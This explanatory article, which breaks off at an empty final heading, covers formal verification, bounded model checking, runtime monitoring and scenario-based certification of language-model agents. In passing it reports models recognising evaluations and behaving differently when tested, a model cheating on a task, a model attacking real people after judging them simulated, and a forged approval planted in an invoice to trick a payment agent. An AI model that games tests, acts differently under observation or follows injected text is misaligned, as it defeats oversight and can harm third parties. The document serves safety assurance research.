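# Formal verification, bounded model checking and runtime monitoring of language-model agents: what they can guarantee beyond simulated tests

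## What simulated tests show about an agent, and what a proof would add

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as searching files, running commands, sending email or moving money. Developers mostly judge agents before release by running them through simulated situations and counting the failures, which gives statistical evidence about similar situations. Formal verification, an older discipline from computer science, uses logic to prove that a system obeys a precisely stated rule in every case the mathematics covers, including cases nobody has tried. Two related techniques give narrower guarantees, usually with less effort. Bounded model checking searches a system's possible behaviour up to a fixed number of steps, and runtime monitoring checks a system's actions against formal rules while it runs.

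Engineers in aerospace, defence and cybersecurity use formal methods widely. *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, a position paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, argues that these methods have spread slowly elsewhere because they are hard to learn, scale poorly and are difficult to adapt to changing requirements.

### The agent loop and a payment rule

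*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either gives a final reply or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model gives its final reply. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and results is called the trace.

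The model in this loop outputs only text. The harness, which is ordinary code, carries out actions such as deleting a file or sending money.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might have three tools, one for reading invoices, one for asking a manager's approval and one for ordering bank transfers. The company forbids the agent to transfer more than 10,000 dollars without a human approval for that payee and amount. When the agent works correctly, it reads an invoice for 14,000 dollars, asks for approval, receives it and pays. It breaks the rule if the invoice contains a false statement that the manager has already agreed, and the model treats that statement as approval and orders the transfer.

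### Testing by simulation

A developer builds scenarios to find out how often the bad run happens. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, calls each scenario a task, with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it a trial. A second language model often plays the user. Graders then inspect the trace, the final state of the simulated world, or both. One of the guide's examples, a customer-service task, requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and finish within ten turns. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking, so a grader has to check the final state to see whether the booking exists. For the payment rule, checking the final bank balance is not enough, because it does not show whether an approval came before the transfer.

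Repeated trials are necessary because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Still, simulation has an advantage over every method described below, because it tests the model and the harness together and can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a rule about.

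### What a clean record establishes

Suppose an agent breaches its rule in a fraction p of scenarios, and a tester draws n scenarios independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against any value of p that would have made such a record unlikely, and statisticians conventionally put "unlikely" at 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

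as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "3/n" rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. It carries over directly to agents: *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to work out that a claim of damage in under 1% of runs needs a few hundred clean runs per condition.

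So 1,800 passes out of 1,800 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.17%. If the payment agent makes a thousand large transfers a day, a 0.17% failure rate would mean one or two unapproved transfers a day. An agent that fails once in a thousand scenarios would pass all 1,800 about one time in six. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million passes and no failures.

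Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, written at a security vendor's research lab, uses the same arithmetic to argue that such tests are useful for common failures. If an agent fails 1% of the time, fewer than 300 trials are enough to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. If it fails once in ten thousand trials, nearly 30,000 are needed. Kaur also describes a way to reduce the number of trials. If an adaptive attack succeeds against nine in ten unsafe systems but only one in ten safe ones, a single failed attack provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure from a fixed list probing for a one-in-a-thousand failure. These figures are illustrative, and the method requires first measuring the attack's success rate on a system known to be unsafe, which laboratories almost never report.

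Showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical amount of testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that an observer with no prior opinion, after watching a program run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another t. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion, which would take over 100,000 years. A repair may introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence in the repaired program has to come largely from fresh running time. A new model version or a rewritten prompt raises the same problem for an agent.

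All these figures assume independent scenarios, but scenario writers tend to work from templates. If 1,800 scenarios come in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family, the standard correction that Kaur applies divides the sample size by 1.9. That leaves about 950 effective scenarios and raises the bound from 0.17% to about 0.32%.

The bound also holds only if the test scenarios have the same distribution as those in real use, and more testing does not correct a mismatch. Suppose that no test invoice contains a forged approval, while a tenth of real invoices do. The agent could then pass every test and still fail on every forgery. Kaur shows mathematically that without an assumption linking test cases to deployment, zero failures in testing puts no upper limit on failures in deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical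 certificates for agents that work in several steps, warns that its certificates rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

There are two reasons to doubt that an agent's test results predict its behavior in real use. Attackers search for an input that works and then reuse it, so a weakness that random inputs would trigger one time in a million can cause a failure every time once someone has found it. Models can also often tell a test from real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results overstate how well it will behave in use, even if the scenarios are perfectly realistic.

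### Stating the rule exactly

A proof needs a specification: a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. Rules for agents are mostly about order in time, and logicians express order with temporal operators. "Always A" holds at a given moment if A is true then and at every later moment. "Eventually A" holds if A is true then or at some later moment. "Once A" looks backwards, and holds if A is true then or was true at some earlier moment. With these the payment rule becomes, for every payee p and amount a,

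always ( transfer(p, a) and a > 10,000 → once approved(p, a) )

where the arrow means "implies". The formula makes some awkward questions easier to see. Two transfers of 9,000 dollars to the same payee do not breach it. Nor does paying the same 14,000 dollars five times on one approval, because "once approved" stays true for ever after. A company that objects to either needs a different formula, perhaps with daily totals or with approvals that a transfer uses up. The word "approved" needs care too. It has to refer to an event that the approval system records when a manager presses a button, and not to a sentence somewhere in the conversation.

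The payment rule is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. Any breach shows up in a finite trace: when the unapproved transfer goes out, nothing later can undo the breach. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example

always ( approved(p, a) → eventually transfer(p, a) )

and no finite trace can refute it. If the supplier is still waiting after fifty steps, the payment may yet come at the fifty-first. Adding a deadline, such as "within twenty steps", turns the requirement into a safety property that a program can check.

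An agent can satisfy the payment rule by never paying anybody. For this reason, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in their systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, favour the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks completed correctly without breaching the specification. They also treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence and judge each formula over the completed run, so "eventually" means "before the run ends".

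### Four ways to check it

In deductive verification, an engineer attaches to each function a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. A tool such as Dafny then checks that the postcondition follows from the code. For a loop, the engineer also supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. In the payment harness, the postcondition would be that if the function sends a transfer above 10,000 dollars, the approval log contains a matching entry. The incoming tool call is an input to this function, and the proof places no restriction on it, so the proof covers any text the model might produce, including text that an attacker has dictated. A successful proof means that the program meets the specification on every input, provided that the trusted base is correct. The trusted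 base includes the compiler, the operating system, the approval log and anything else the proof takes for granted. A failed proof attempt does not show that the code is wrong, because the invariant may be too weak.

Model checking examines a mathematical model of the system, made up of possible states and the transitions between them. The checker searches every reachable state and returns either confirmation that none breaches the specification or a sequence of steps that leads to a breach. The language model can be represented as able to make any tool call at any step. The number of states can make this search difficult. A model that tracks only whether a manager has approved each of twenty pending invoices already has over a million states, and each further invoice doubles the number. Engineers therefore simplify the model, and a finding of no breach applies to the simplified version. Whether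 the finding extends to the running software depends on how accurately the simplified model represents that software.

Bounded model checking limits the search to runs of at most k steps. A tool writes one long formula stating that a bad run exists:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ( B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ) )

Here I describes the permitted starting states, T the permitted steps and B a breach; ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of numbers, strings and similar data makes a formula true, then checks this formula. If it finds such a choice, the engineer can examine a concrete breach step by step. If it shows that none exists, no run of k steps or fewer breaches the specification. A breach at step k + 1 remains possible unless a separate argument rules it out.

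Runtime monitoring checks a single trace as it grows. A monitor for the payment rule keeps a list of approved pairs of payee and amount, and blocks any transfer above 10,000 dollars whose pair is not on the list. Its result applies only to the current run so far. The monitor needs no model of the agent and can handle plans that the agent improvises, but it does need complete mediation, which means that every outside effect of the agent passes through the checked interface. If the payment agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank, it can make transfers that the monitor doesn't check. Real harnesses have such gaps. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and tools that the user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

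A checker is sound if every system it passes satisfies the specification, and complete if it passes every system that does. An unsound checker can miss breaches, while an incomplete one can raise false alarms or give no answer. Each property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rice's theorem implies that no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, so practical tools restrict the programs, limit the steps or ask a person for help. A finite set of simulated tests is an unsound way to certify an agent, because agents that breach the rule can still pass. A bounded model checker is sound only for the first k steps.

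For the payment rule, a proof would replace "at most 0.17%, if the scenarios resemble real use" with "never, if the trusted base is right". That is a large gain, but only on one rule, and it doesn't show that the agent pays the correct supplier. Littlewood and Strigini doubted even this gain, because proofs can contain mistakes and because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce the mistakes, and much of that reduction now comes from machine checking. The gap between the description and the real world has not closed in the same way; for example, a theorem about log entries remains true even if a manager approves a forged invoice.

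### The evidence so far

The review by Dantas and colleagues is the most systematic account of how far researchers have taken these methods for agents. The team followed PRISMA 2020, a medical standard for systematic reviews, and searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026. One reviewer screened 71 records by title and abstract, read 47 in full and kept 38 studies. In September, three team members repeated the search as a check and screened the 37 records it returned. Their judgments agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the repeat search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three raters judged three of those 13 to be out of scope. They also found 11 relevant records that the review had missed. The team reports all of this, and the 38 studies are best read as a sample of the field.

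The review's main finding is that no approach combines soundness, completeness, scalability, semantic grounding and utility preservation. Semantic grounding means roughly that the formal rule captures what people meant by it, and utility preservation means that the agent still gets its work done. Static checks give guarantees before deployment, but only for workflows fixed in advance. Model checking has handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a separate review, likewise found that most systems in its field had been tested only on small or simplified examples. Runtime monitors handle improvised plans but guarantee only single steps or short stretches. Language models that judge other models' plans scale well but offer no formal guarantee. Grounding and utility are also problems. On one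 benchmark, at most about a third of machine translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In one experiment, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed under 5% of tasks safely.

How much this matters depends on the rule. The payment limit does not need all five properties at full strength. A company can state it in one line and enforce it with a check at the moment of transfer, which adds almost no overhead. A requirement such as "do not reveal confidential information" is harder to check, because its meaning is hard to define and a breach may be spread over many steps that look harmless. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found a similar shortfall across 100 papers on security agents. Researchers had built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

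Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence behind nine principal claims with GRADE, a medical scheme that rates certainty from high to very low, with ratings lowered for weak studies, conflicting results, narrow settings or too little data. Seven claims were rated very low, meaning that further studies would probably change the reported figures substantially, and two were rated moderate. Even these ratings are generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at high, while the GRADE guidelines start observational studies at low. They tell stricter readers to lower each rating by one level. Neither of the moderate claims is evidence that any method makes an agent safer. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

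GRADE suits measured quantities, such as the share of attacks that a monitor stops, but it fits proofs less well. A machine-checked theorem about a harness does not become more certain when a second laboratory proves it again. An outsider can usefully check whether the specification is right and whether the trusted base holds in the running system.

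## The Trust Certificate: a deployment gate based on simulated scenarios

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a procedure for using simulated scenarios to decide whether to deploy an agent. The company writes down what the agent may do, generates scenarios from a formal description of the relevant regulations, and runs the agent through them. If the agent passes enough of them, it receives a Trust Certificate, and the deployment software admits it to production. The certificate is a form of scenario-based attestation, a signed statement that a given agent version passed a given set of simulated scenarios.

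In the paper's motivating case, an agent at a Vietnamese commercial bank screened new customers for money laundering in shadow mode (alongside the bank's normal process). It twice failed to match a customer to the United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Vietnamese law holds the bank, not the software vendor, liable for a missed match.

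### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal call the space in which an agent may work its operational envelope. It has five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must hold in every run, the regulations that limit its decisions, and its level of autonomy. At level L0, the agent only makes suggestions, and a person approves every action. At L1, a person approves the agent's plan. At L2, the agent acts alone within set limits and asks for help when its confidence is low. At L3, it acts alone throughout and reports afterwards.

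One worked example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial technology company. It may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report and pass cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. It must never tell customers that it has reported them, and it must always verify identity before giving access to an account. Its autonomy level is L2. An envelope for the payment agent would list its three tools, limit it to supplier invoices and include the 10,000-dollar approval rule among the safety properties.

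A trace complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is on the permitted list, the subject is within scope, and every safety property and regulation holds. The permitted list is the easiest part to enforce, because a program can check a tool's name against it. Scope is harder, because software has to extract concepts from the agent's text before it can decide whether a step concerns a subject such as sanctions, and an extraction mistake can change the verdict. The identity rule depends on the order of steps, so the recorded state must include whether the agent has already verified the customer.

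### From regulations to scenarios

The scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles, business measures and regulations. For each regulation, the proposed algorithm writes at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule correctly and one in which it should detect and reject a violation. If a rule contains a number, the algorithm adds scenarios on either side of it. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, so the algorithm would test amounts just below and just above that figure. It then adds scenarios about business measures, such as calculating an insurer's ratio of losses and expenses to premiums, and scenarios with attacks on each action the agent may take.

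This gives the tester a measure of coverage, the share of regulations that at least one scenario tests. It is more informative than a count of scenarios, because a thousand scenarios about one regulation leave the others untested. But a regulation missing from the ontology produces no scenarios and does not lower the coverage score. The algorithm is still only planned, and the company's current software fills in templates that people curate by hand.

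### The certificate and the gate

The certificate contains the envelope, the scenarios and their results, the overall verdict, the date and a cryptographic signature. The signature ties the certificate to one combination of agent code, model version and ontology version. The certificate becomes invalid if any of these changes, and it expires after a set time.

The binding has gaps. A company that rents a model over the internet can record the provider's version name, but it cannot check that the model behind the name has stayed the same. The signature does not cover outside tools either, so a tool's owner could change what the tool does without invalidating the certificate. Tuan and Sanyal describe the certificate as machine-verifiable, but a machine can use the signature to verify only who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since, not that the agent is safe.

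A second language model, the judge, grades each scenario as a pass or fail by assessing whether the agent's response follows the regulations, uses domain terms correctly, stays inside the envelope and resists manipulation. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved for production. If it passes between 80% and 95%, the verdict is conditional, and an authorised person must review the agent before it goes into production. Below 80%, the gate blocks it. The gate would operate beneath the application so that application code could not bypass it. Both the gate and the software that runs the scenarios are only proposed designs. Tuan and Sanyal call the two thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against incidents in real deployments.

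### The pilot

The pilot compared ways of writing scenarios and did not certify any agent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote test suites under four conditions. In the first, a plain prompt included only the agent's role and industry. In the persona condition, the model combined five types of user with six kinds of situation, much as Lyzr's commercial simulation product does. In the retrieval condition, it received eight passages from the ontology. In the fourth condition, it received the structured ontology, with 30% of the regulations held back.

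Each condition ran three times in each of five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. This produced 60 suites of 30 scenarios, 1,800 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which of 125 regulatory requirements, 25 per setting, the scenarios tested. The pilot also included 25 faults planted in agents' instructions. In one, a Vietnamese banking agent's instructions allowed loans up to 30 days overdue in the safest class, when the correct limit is 10 days. For each fault, the judge decided whether a suite contained a scenario that ought to reveal it, and whether that scenario did reveal it when run on the faulty agent.

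| How the model wrote the scenarios | Requirements covered | Faults a scenario should reveal | Faults revealed in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Personas | 33.1% | 57% | 53% |
| Retrieved text | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | 55% | 40% |

The ontology's coverage advantage over personas is statistically significant, but its advantages over the plain prompt and retrieved text are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Vietnamese banking, retrieved text reached 57% coverage, compared with 49% for the ontology. A company that already has the text of its regulations therefore has little evidence here that formalizing them would improve coverage.

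Before the study, Tuan and Sanyal set 15 percentage points as the smallest difference in coverage that would matter in practice, and the 15.2-point gain over personas only just exceeds it. They also report that the ontology scenarios were the most specific to their industry, scoring 4.77 out of 5 against 4.53 to 4.62 for the others. That result is statistically strong, but the gap is at most about a quarter of a point, well short of the full point they had set as the difference that would matter.

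The fault results are more worrying for a deployment gate, because a gate that relied on the ontology suites would have missed 60% of the planted faults. None of the four methods was good enough, and the pilot found no significant difference between them. Coverage also fell short. The certificate's rules require scenarios for at least 95% of applicable regulations, and the best method covered less than half on average.

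Tuan and Sanyal repeated the experiment with two other models writing the scenarios, for 5,400 scenarios in total. The ontology suites again had higher coverage than the persona suites, by 11.2 points with Gemma 4 26B and 14.4 with Qwen 2.5 72B. These ontology suites revealed 51% and 56% of the faults, so the 40% figure partly depends on which model wrote the scenarios.

There are reasons to discount the favourable results. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform under study. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist that served as the independent standard, which is why the paper calls the held-back regulations a "pseudo-control". In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged scenarios that it had written, and language models may favour their own work. The repeat experiments used a different writer with the same judge. The paper discloses all of this and reports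 its unfavourable findings in full. Those findings are more credible, because any bias from these sources would probably have made the results look better.

### What an approval is worth

No agent in the pilot reached the 95% threshold, but it is possible to work out what reaching it would mean. Suppose a company tests an agent on one suite of the pilot's size and the agent passes 29 of 30 scenarios. That is 96.7%, so the verdict is approval. The 3/n rule covers only records with no failures. With one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution of

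(1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.05

where the left side is the chance of at most one failure in 30 independent scenarios. The solution is p ≈ 0.149. The approved agent could be failing in about 15% of such situations.

An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would gain approval on about 18% of attempts. The design sets no limit on attempts, and every code change requires a new certificate. If a developer makes five trivial changes and runs a fresh suite after each, the chance that at least one version gains approval is about 64%.

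A larger suite reduces the uncertainty in the pass rate but doesn't change the share of failures the gate tolerates. An agent could fail 90 of 1,800 scenarios and still have a pass rate of exactly 95%. Those 90 failures could all involve the same rule, because the verdict depends on a single rate across all scenarios. If a suite of 100 contained five tests of the payment rule, an agent that made an unapproved transfer in all five could still be approved. This conflicts with the envelope, which requires safety properties to hold in every run. A better gate would reject an agent after any breach of a safety property and use the pass rate only for qualities where some errors are acceptable.

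The judge's errors can also inflate the pass rate. If an agent fails 10% of scenarios and the judge misses half of those failures, the recorded pass rate is 95%. Before relying on the threshold, a company would need to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions to find out how often it misses a real failure. Tuan and Sanyal leave comparison with human experts to future work.

### Models that suspect a test

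The calculations above assume that an agent behaves in a scenario as it would in real use, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

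A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion affected a decision. A judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

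Other experiments suggest that models can behave either better or worse in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that a task on which it tended to cheat was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this one line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings tentative, and they come from a few days' work on one artificial task. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

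That last finding matters for the Trust Certificate because a scenario's purpose is easy to guess when the algorithm writes it from a single regulation and uses an amount just over a legal threshold. An agent that guesses correctly may attend more closely to that regulation than it would in ordinary work, which would make the pass rate too high. Nobody has measured this effect for the certificate's scenarios, so it remains a plausible worry. A company could test for it by hiding the same regulatory decision inside a long, dull task and comparing the pass rates.

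A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agent in production might treat a real payment as an exercise, and a certificate gives no protection against that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

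Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried it with about 100,000 publicly available conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. On average, the predicted failure rates were within roughly a factor of three of the real ones. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chat records contain little of what agents now do. A bank that runs an agent in shadow mode collects more suitable records because they come from its own customers and systems.

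### From simulation to proof

Tuan and Sanyal propose a scale of five levels, V1 to V5, for going beyond statistical evidence. V1 is simulation. V2 is probabilistic bounded model checking, which gives the probability that a run of limited length obeys a rule. V3 is a runtime monitor, V4 is ordinary bounded model checking, and V5 is theorem proving, which covers runs of any length. A company could begin at V1 and move its most important rules to higher levels. The pilot tested only the scenario writing needed for V1.

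The scale is a useful list of methods but a misleading ranking. A runtime monitor that blocks every unapproved transfer may protect the payment company better than a V4 proof about a simplified model of the agent, if no transfer can bypass the monitor. The scale also does not separate the language model from the harness. Tuan and Sanyal warn that V4 and V5 may be computationally infeasible for agents with many possible states. This is a serious obstacle to proving what a language model will choose, but a much smaller obstacle to proving what a small piece of ordinary code will do with that choice.

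There is also a mistake in the definition of V2. For a rule φ and runs of at most k steps, the definition requires

P( a run satisfies φ ) ≥ 1 − δ

and the paper describes this as a guarantee that φ holds "with confidence 1−δ across all traces" of that length. These are different claims. If δ is 0.05, the formula allows one run in twenty to break the rule, and it would allow this even if the company knew the probability exactly. Confidence concerns something else: how reliable a method is at estimating a probability that nobody knows. A useful guarantee needs both numbers, for example "with 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs comply", which takes 59 clean runs. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 90 clean runs.

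The confusion could be harmful on a certificate. A compliance officer who reads that an agent reports large transactions "with 95% confidence" may conclude that it almost certainly reports them all, when it could be failing to report one in twenty.

The paper's example of a formal rule has a different problem. It concerns the report that US banks must file on large cash transactions:

always ( amount > 10,000 → eventually file_report )

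Suppose an agent handles a cash deposit of 12,000 dollars on Monday and has filed no report by Friday. The reporting rule is a liveness property with no deadline, so a monitor can never call the delay a violation. It cannot declare the rule satisfied either, since another large deposit may always follow. When the verdict is "violated", the paper's monitoring algorithm pauses the agent, undoes its action or calls a person. For this rule the verdict is "inconclusive" after every event, so the algorithm only adds one to a counter, and the paper states no limit at which anyone acts. A company that set such a limit would in effect be adding a deadline to the rule.

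In simulation, the same formula can produce the opposite error. Scenarios stop after 60 seconds by default, so if the tester takes "eventually" to mean "before the scenario ends", an agent that would have filed the report the next morning fails the test.

Federal regulations already supply a deadline, because they give banks 15 days to file. A better rule would be

always ( cash_transaction(c) and amount(c) > 10,000 → report(c) within 15 days )

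Naming the transaction c also prevents a single report from satisfying the requirement for any number of earlier transactions, which the original formula allowed. A trace that reaches the sixteenth day without the report now violates the rule. The monitor needs a clock as well as a record of the agent's actions to detect this, because an agent that has stopped working produces no new events to check. Blocking an action can prevent an unapproved transfer, but here the breach is a failure to act, so the monitor would have to alert a person or file the report itself before the deadline.

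## PocketFlow: proving that the harness blocks forbidden actions whatever the model does

A proof about the harness can assume that the language model may choose any action at every step and show that the harness still does nothing forbidden, so it does not have to predict the model's choices. Moon and Varshney (2026) call this containment verification and applied it to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines of Python. To their knowledge, nobody had deductively verified an agent framework before.

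Most work on agent safety focuses on the model, through training, instructions or tests. Moon and Varshney argue that any resulting guarantee depends on learned behaviour that nobody can verify.

### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Some program verifiers have a command called havoc, which gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type. Whatever the engineer then proves must hold for every such value. Containment verification puts a havoc command where the language model would be, and the value it produces is an action. For the payment agent, the type of actions would have three forms:

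read_invoice(i), request_approval(p, a), transfer(p, a)

where i is any invoice, p any payee and a any amount. The model may order a transfer of 14,000 dollars before it has read a single invoice, or repeat the same order a thousand times. How likely these choices are makes no difference to the proof.

Moon and Varshney describe a harness as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them starting states, and a set of possible steps. The notation

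s —(a, e)→ s′

means that in state s, when the model chooses action a, the harness can produce event e and move to state s′. An event is an effect at the harness's boundary, such as an order to the bank. Rejecting an action also counts as an event. The system must be total, which means that every state has at least one step for every action, so the model cannot choose an action that the description leaves out.

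The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on a single step. For the payment rule it would be:

if e = sent(p, a) and a > 10,000, then (p, a) ∈ approved(s)

where approved(s) is the set of payee and amount pairs that a manager has approved so far. The temporal formula for this rule used "once" to look back along the trace. A condition on one step cannot look back, so the state has to carry the relevant history forward. A liveness rule does not fit this form at all, because no single step breaches it.

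### Refinement and the soundness theorem

The method models the harness as two transition systems. The abstract one, M, is simplified, while the concrete one, I, follows the harness's program in detail. In the payment case, M's state could be just the set of approved pairs, while I's state would hold a log with the time, manager, payee, amount and status of every request. A relation R links a state of M to a state of I when the pairs marked as approved in the log are exactly the pairs in the set. A second relation, Q, links the events of the two systems.

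I refines M if three conditions hold:

- R1: R links every starting state of I to a starting state of M.
- R2: Suppose R links s_M to s_I, and I can take the step s_I —(a, e_I)→ s′_I. Then M can take a step s_M —(a, e_M)→ s′_M with the same action, such that Q links the two events and R links the two new states.
- R3: For every such pair of steps, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s′_M) implies Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s′_I).

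For the payment agent, R1 holds because an empty log matches an empty set. R2 needs a check for each form of action. When the model requests an approval, the manager may agree or refuse, so each system has two possible steps, and the engineer matches agreement with agreement and refusal with refusal. When the model orders a large transfer, the harness searches the log. If it finds the approval, the pair is also in M's set, and both systems send the money. Otherwise both reject the order. R3 holds because the two policies require the same approval, one in terms of the set and the other in terms of the log.

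Now suppose a programmer made the search compare payees but not amounts. A manager approves a payment of $14,000 to a supplier, and the model orders a payment of $90,000 to the same supplier. The harness finds the supplier's entry and sends the money. M has no matching step, because its set does not contain that supplier with that amount. R2 is therefore false, and Dafny will not accept a proof of it. A simulated test would have caught the bug only if a scenario included an order to pay an approved payee a different amount from the one approved.

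A havoc trace is any run with unrestricted actions. The soundness theorem states that if every step of every havoc trace of M satisfies Π_M, and I refines M, then every step of every trace of I satisfies Π_I, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction along the trace. For any run of I, R1 gives a starting state of M linked to I's starting state. Whenever the two systems are in linked states, R2 gives M a step with the same action as I's next step, and the resulting states are also linked. Repeating this builds a run of M that matches the run of I step by step. Since havoc allows any sequence of actions, the run of M is a havoc trace, so every step of it is safe by the first premise. By R3, the corresponding steps of I are safe too.

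The theorem covers every sequence of actions a model could produce, and its proof uses no other information about the model. It therefore holds even if the model has read the harness's source code and planned a hundred steps ahead.

### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does one job and returns a label that determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney chose it because larger frameworks such as LangChain contain the same kind of loop in a less visible form.

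The verified version gives the model four types of action, and the policy restricts three kinds of event. The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take steps only until it reaches a fixed limit. The final theorem establishes three invariants that hold in every state of every run: each recorded file path starts with the workspace's path, each recorded tool call is on the list, and the step count is within the limit. The induction also needs some bookkeeping facts, such as that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step count.

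This is a modest policy. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, so a payment agent with a transfer tool on its list could send any amount to anybody. Under the file rule, as stated in the published lemma, a path complies if its text begins with the workspace path. If the workspace is /work, then /work/../private/payroll complies, but on most systems it leads outside the workspace. Unless some other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the payroll file without contradicting the theorem. Moon and Varshney call failures of this general kind property-completeness gaps, where the formal policy does not capture the intended one.

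The proof consists of six Dafny modules: the types, the abstract system, the concrete system, the refinement obligations, the refinement proof and the final theorem. Dafny's compiler translates the verified program into Python, and a little connecting code supplies a real model's actions in place of the arbitrary ones (havoc) used in the proof. The guarantee therefore applies to this compiled version, not to the ordinary PocketFlow package. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled harness on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

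### Specifications written by language models

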